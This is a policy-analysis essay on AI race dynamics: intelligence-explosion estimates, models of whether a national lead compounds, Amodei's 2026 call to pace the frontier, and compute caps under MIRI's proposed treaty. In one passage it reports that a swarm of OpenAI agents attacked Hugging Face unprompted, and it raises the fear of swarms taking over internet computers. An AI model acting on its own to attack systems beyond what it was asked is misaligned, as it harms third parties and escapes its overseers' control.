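Eth and Davidson estimate which case is realistic by comparing the past speed of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. They put most weight on language models. For training, they start from the eight-month halving time that Ho and his colleagues found, which they think understates the speed of progress. The cost of running a model has halved about every three and a half months, but partly because hardware got cheaper, so they settle on six months for both training and running. They conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster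 than the research workforce, so r is probably above 1.

One problem with this argument is that as companies added researchers, they also bought far more chips, which let them run more and larger experiments. If the extra chips caused part of the progress, then adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the historical record suggests, and the true r could be below 1.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that fixed compute would slow progress, but they think there are ways around it. One is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency quadruples, a test that needed 1,000 chips needs only 250, so the same data centre can run four times as many. This reply is weaker if the benefits of many improvements appear only in very large runs, as the transformer's did, because small tests could then miss them.

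*AI 2027* predicts an intelligence explosion, even though it assumes a severe shortage of compute for experiments. In its scenario for March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster.

Training time is the other obstacle. If each new model takes three months to train, a company can produce at most four generations a year, however good its researchers are. It could use efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If each run took half as long as the last, the runs would take 3 months, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and any number of them would take less than six months in total. But an efficiency gain used to shorten a run can't also make the model more capable, so the company would need larger gains to do both. In the scenario, OpenBrain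 avoids the problem by mostly giving up giant new training runs and updating its existing model almost continuously.

An explosion would also reach a limit. AI 2027 gives an example in which the cost of training a model like GPT-4 can halve only 5 to 10 more times, which would reduce it by a factor of 32 to about 1,000. If ordinary research achieved one halving a year, research at 100 times the speed would use up all of them in 18 to 37 days. A rival six months behind could still get the same savings later, so the leader would have to do something lasting with its advantage before then.

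The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. Nobody has built a system that fully automates AI research, so nobody has seen the loop run without people. Epoch AI thinks AI's contribution to research has been small so far, and AI 2027 acknowledges great uncertainty about its size. A modest speed-up today doesn't rule out an explosion later, because the argument is about what happens once no human bottlenecks remain.

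### When a lead compounds and when it erodes

Technological leads have usually faded. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay that summarises a longer RAND report of the same name, cites Britain's early monopoly on industrial machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors. Other countries copied the technology, invested in their own, and gained on the leader as it found further improvements harder to make. Many people saw DeepSeek's R1 as another example.

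The full report asks what would have to be true for AI to be different. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a leader and a follower with two main gaps between them. One gap, x, is in the quality of their AI, and the other, z, is in how widely they use it. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have faded, the gaps change at the rates

dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx + cz

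Here a and c describe how each gap changes on its own, and each is negative when copying and catch-up shrink its gap. The gaps are connected by β, which measures how much a country learns from using AI widely, and ρ, which measures how much that use grows as AI improves. The lead erodes if a + c is negative and a × c is greater than β × ρ, and otherwise it compounds.

In Sytsma's "scaling wall" example, a and c are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. Because ac (0.0625) is much larger than βρ (0.005), copying closes the gap and the two sides return to parity. In the "development flywheel" example, a and c are both −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. Now ac (0.04) is smaller than βρ (0.81), so the lead compounds, even though copying alone would halve the gap in quality every three and a half years. In an intelligence explosion, a is positive because better AI produces better AI, and the lead compounds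 no matter how easily the use of AI spreads.

A lead can also compound through hardware. The leader earns more, spends the money on chips and data centres, and uses them to run and improve more AI. The lead can grow this way even if the leader's methods leak, because a rival that copies them still can't afford the hardware. Efficiency gains like DeepSeek's do little to close that gap.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying values. The lead eroded in about a fifth of them. In roughly half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The length of the initial advantage, which ranged from 3 to 24 months, hardly changed how often the lead eroded, but it affected how extreme the outcome was. When investment responded quickly, the hundredfold gap appeared in 46 percent of runs with a 3-month advantage and 62 percent of runs with a 24-month one.

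These percentages should not be read as probabilities, because they depend heavily on the values the simulation allowed. It drew values of *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI progress fed on itself from the start in about five runs out of eight. The upper limit comes from Eth and Davidson's estimates, so the results are not independent support for their argument. No data were available to estimate β and ρ.

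The model may also make copying too slow. In the model, copying alone takes more than two years to halve the gap in quality, even at its fastest. If American companies stopped improving their AI systems today, Chinese companies would probably catch up much sooner, judging by their usual seven-month lag.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive a. Given the odds of the draw, about 1,500 runs had a negative a, and only 82 of those reached the gap. In this model, an overwhelming lead within 20 years depends almost entirely on an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up. Such a lead also takes a long time to build by the standards of *AI 2027*. The median was about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 without one, although the fastest run took three. The model measures income rather than military power, and it leaves out allies and AI accidents.

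Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent the hundredfold gap. If it waited until the leader was five times richer and then tried hard to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, it succeeded in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one. Acting earlier raised the success rate with an intelligence explosion to about 25 percent. A rival that expects an intelligence explosion therefore has a strong reason to steal or sabotage before the leader automates its research, when a lead of a few months still looks harmless.

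## Slowing down or capping compute: how fast a lead is spent

A leader can also deliberately use up its lead by developing AI more slowly than it could. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

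Amodei wants companies to let independent evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what other companies decide. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue throughout. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn a lot from the models they have.

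However, an agreement among democracies wouldn't bind China. Qian quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports, including tighter chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation.

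A leader that slows down can gain only as much extra time as the length of its lead before the rival catches up. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its normal pace, while the rival carries on as before. The leader loses 1 − s months of its lead every month, so the lead runs out after L/(1 − s) months. At half speed, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months. In that time the leader makes progress that would normally take seven months, so it has gained seven extra months. The gain is the same for any other value of s below 1.

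In a second essay, published on November 30, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That is less than the year or two he wants, so a slowdown by democracies alone can provide that time only if their lead grows first or the rival slows down too.

Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. It delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model do what its developers intend). Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. A company that slows down alone mostly loses ground to its American competitors. America's lead over China hardly shrinks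 while the others keep going, but the world gains little extra time.

Amodei also wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor. Anthropic's own rule is 14 days and exempts safety research. Such a wait delays progress by less than its full length, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would make research one and a half times as fast, three months of work with the old model would take two months with the new one, so a 90-day wait delays progress by about a month. If the new model would triple the speed, the delay is two months. The wait would therefore slow progress most when AI contributes most to research, which fits Amodei's comparison of it to a control rod in a reactor.

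### How a slowdown affects a rival that copies

ChinaTalk concluded in December 2026 that if the United States slowed down, its AI lead over China would survive better than many people expect. It compared Chinese companies to cyclists who face less wind because they ride close behind a leader. Chinese companies benefit from copying American work, and they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

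The earlier model of a copying rival can show how much this matters if the leader's yearly progress, v, is allowed to fall below 12 months. As before, h is the rival's own yearly progress and c is the rate at which copying closes the gap D:

dD/dt = v − h − cD

Suppose that at normal speed, when v is 12, the gap has settled at six months. This fixes c at (12 − h)/6. The leader then slows to half speed, so v falls to 6.

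| Rival's yearly progress from its own research (h) | Lead after one year at half speed | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (no copying) | None | The rival goes ahead |
| 8 months | 1.6 months | The rival goes ahead after about 20 months |
| 6 months | 2.2 months | The lead shrinks toward zero |
| 4 months | 2.7 months | The lead settles at 1.5 months |

The values are illustrative, and h is hard to measure for China. In every row, the leader loses more than half its lead in the first year, even if the rival depends heavily on copying. That dependence mainly affects whether the rival eventually overtakes the leader. If the rival's own research can't exceed half the leader's normal pace, it never passes a leader working at half speed.

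Longer testing before release has a different effect, because a company that holds a model back can keep improving its systems at full speed. Suppose h is 6 and American companies switch from releasing models at once to holding each one for six months. If the rival can copy only public models, it will seem to have almost caught up after the first six months, when it is just 1.3 months behind the best of them. But it will be 7.3 months behind the best American system, which no outsider can use yet. If the companies keep up the practice, the gap to public models returns to six months and the gap to the best American system grows toward 12.

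ChinaTalk similarly argues that if following closely is worth about six months to China, a six-month delay deprives it of about six months of new models to learn from. The newsletter essay *America First* suggests that a delay could affect open-weight models from the rest of the world in the same way, but admits this is speculation. The delay protects the lead only if the rival can't steal the hidden models or learn how the leader made them. It also doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, which is what worries Amodei.

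### How much ground a leader loses by giving up compute

The United States could instead limit the compute its companies use to develop AI. ChinaTalk expects this to shorten the lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. It uses the Institute for Progress's estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead without distillation. If American companies stopped using half their compute for development, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8. Since ln(8)/ln(16) is 3/4, the lead would fall by only a quarter, to just under ten months. Giving up three-quarters of the compute would cut the lead in half.

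But experiments also need compute, so a limit slows research for as long as it lasts. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research perhaps 1.9 times faster at equal capability. If research speed is proportional to a fixed power of compute, that power is ln(1.9)/ln(3.5), or about 0.5, and a company that halved its compute would do research at about 70 percent of its former speed.

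Suppose that each year methods normally improve 6.5-fold and each side's chips double. If the leader slows to 70 percent speed, its methods improve only 3.7-fold a year. It then loses about 2.6 months of lead every year, on top of the initial three months, unless the rival also slows down because it has fewer new methods to copy.

Parrack still thinks the United States has room to slow down, because its real advantage over China is having nine times as much compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. By the same arithmetic, an American company that gave up half its compute would still do research about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. If the two countries had equally good AI, the United States could also run about nine times as many AI workers. A slowdown would also give companies time to improve their security against theft. It might not even delay progress much overall,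 since accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

The weak point in this argument is that China might pool its chips. *AI 2027* assumed that the leading American company would then have only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of the Chinese project. At a ratio of 2, a company that gave up half its compute would lose its entire advantage in research speed. Parrack also considers this objection, but the US government would have to respond by pooling American chips or letting its companies return to full speed.

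ChinaTalk's conclusion also depends on the ratio. With a ratio of 3.5 instead of 16, and effective compute growing 13-fold a year, the lead-time formula gives a lead of about six months without any copying, close to the seven months Epoch AI measures. Copying would then explain little of China's position, and slowing the leader would do little to slow China. The 16-fold figure covers the leading companies of each country together, so which ratio is better depends on how freely methods and chips move between companies.

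### Is any lead large enough to spend?

President Trump opposes slowing down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying in September, "Whoever wins AI wins." Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. This view is most persuasive if AI is about to take over AI research. Six months could then bring as much progress as years of ordinary research, as the discussion of *AI 2027* showed, and a leader that waited could lose far more than the few months it gave up. But that is also when a leader would most need time to check whether it can still control its systems.

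People who would accept a slowdown once the lead is big enough rarely say how big it must be. Qian asked several of them on a trip to Washington, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation, because people who fear losing to China keep finding new reasons to think China is winning.

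Some of these reasons are weak. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is short of chips to use it on. Prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to cover and how a small advantage in them becomes military domination. Qian's evidence about what people in Washington think is anecdotal, but the USCC and Aschenbrenner didn't work out a required lead either.

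A government could answer Qian by deciding in advance what it needs the time for and how many months that would take. But it couldn't easily tell whether its lead was that long. A tenfold compute advantage amounts to a lead of either 25 months or 7, depending on which measurement of efficiency is right. Officials who are afraid of China will probably assume the lower figure.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and that even its best safety practices fall far short.

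### A cap for both sides

A limit that also bound China would not use up the lead in the same way. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. They believe that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

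The draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need none. Developers could add at most 10^23 FLOP of training to models that already existed. Each 8-bit operation would count as a full one, so developers couldn't use 8-bit arithmetic to get around the limits.

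Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors could visit. The small clusters left outside would be too slow for a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so 10^24 FLOP would take nearly two years.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Bilge to ban training runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reserve those above 10^23 FLOP for an international laboratory. Miotti and Wasil would reserve runs above 10^24 FLOP for a similar institution.

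If both sides train at the same cap, the compute ratio between their largest runs is 1, and extra chips no longer produce a lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. It could still run more copies of the permitted models, and it would have the larger stock of chips if the agreement collapsed.

### How efficiency erodes a cap

A fixed cap on FLOP allows more capable models every year. If efficiency grows by a factor of G a year, a cap of K yields what a run of C FLOP yields today after

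ln(C/K) / ln(G) years

If C is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a little more than the largest model of mid-2025 used, it is 500 times the limit of 10^24. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained within the limit could match one trained with C after ln(500)/ln(3), or 5.7 years. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way, and none of them appear in the proposals.

| Limit on a training run | Years if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 16-fold |
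|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP (Bilge's ban) | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban by Scher and colleagues) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 10^22 FLOP (their limit for unsupervised runs) | 9.8 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

The coalition could lower the limits as methods improved, but it would soon have to track very small clusters. If training efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single chip after two and a half years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or desirable.

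Better training methods would also help a country that decided to break the agreement openly. With 100,000 chips at the speed DeepSeek achieved, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 170 days, which leaves other countries some time to respond. If training efficiency tripled each year, after two years the same result would take about 19 days.

Progress under a cap could well be slower than these rates, because they may partly be a side effect of growing budgets. Developers would have less compute for experiments, and once they had learned what they could from models from before the agreement, they would have no newer, stronger ones to distill. Those older models might still allow fairly quick gains at first, because the weights of many are already public.

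### How much compute new methods need

How much a cap would slow the discovery of new methods depends on how much compute that research requires. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, collected 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. Barnett also helped write the MIRI agreement.

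Most of the innovations needed surprisingly little compute. The experiments behind the transformer used a total of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. That total is about 1/250 of the level at which the MIRI agreement would require approval for one run. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of FLOP, usually because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without a full training run. Some of these nine still needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, which spreads the memory that training requires over many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

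Barnett then estimated that a cap at the training compute of GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. Researchers could therefore have developed about half of them on hardware that the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored, since it would monitor only clusters larger than 16 H100s.

If the excluded half of the innovations accounted for half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, threefold annual growth in training efficiency would fall to about 1.7-fold, and it would take 11 years for a training run capped at 10^24 FLOP to yield what 5 × 10^26 FLOP yields now. Progress might be faster than that, because the transformer, which produced more of the gain than almost any other innovation, would have been possible under either cap.

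The study leaves out failed experiments, earlier research that the innovations built on, and most later tests of them in larger models, so the real compute use was higher. It also excludes post-training and whatever companies have kept secret. But scarcity would reduce compute use, because researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

A cap might slow future research more than these results suggest. The FLOP used to develop an innovation has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used has risen about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more, so the trend may not reflect how much they need.

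Barnett thinks export controls are also unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in rival states. A leader that relies on these controls should therefore expect its rival's training efficiency to keep growing even if the rival's supply of chips doesn't.

### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues want decades of time, but a cap on compute alone would probably fail within a few years, so they want governments to ban research that leads toward superintelligence. They worry about sudden jumps as well as gradual progress, and cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, or about two years of average progress at once. Such a jump could make a cap useless with little warning. Researchers might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips.

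The draft agreement would limit training runs above 10^22 FLOP to a list of approved methods. Safe, specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, could get exemptions. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Governments would interview these researchers, gather intelligence on them and encourage whistleblowers. Governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

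Limits on research into training methods would be much harder to enforce than limits on chips. Chips come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity, but a researcher can work out a new method on paper and test it on a machine too small for anyone to monitor. The transformer needed only one such machine. Inspectors could notice an unapproved method in the code for a larger run, but only if the developer declared the run or the inspectors found it. A state that secretly continued this research could save its improvements until it left the agreement. Because its rivals' methods would have been frozen, it might then have a lead that comparing chips would not reveal.

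The ban would also restrict what scientists may study and publish. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, and that this ban might have to be fairly broad within AI. A result about how networks learn could help with safety, medicine and superintelligence at once, and an official would have to decide which of these counted. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that even Amodei's much milder speed limit gives too much power to unchecked regulators. His objection applies more strongly to a ban that requires officials to decide which research is legal.

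Scher and colleagues answer that the current path threatens freedom more, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. If they are right about how close and dangerous superintelligence is, this is a good reason to prefer their agreement to an unrestricted race. It is a weaker reason to prefer the agreement to a cap that leaves research free. Such a cap would delay superintelligence by a few years without putting scientists under surveillance, so a government choosing between the agreement and the cap would have to decide whether that delay is long enough.
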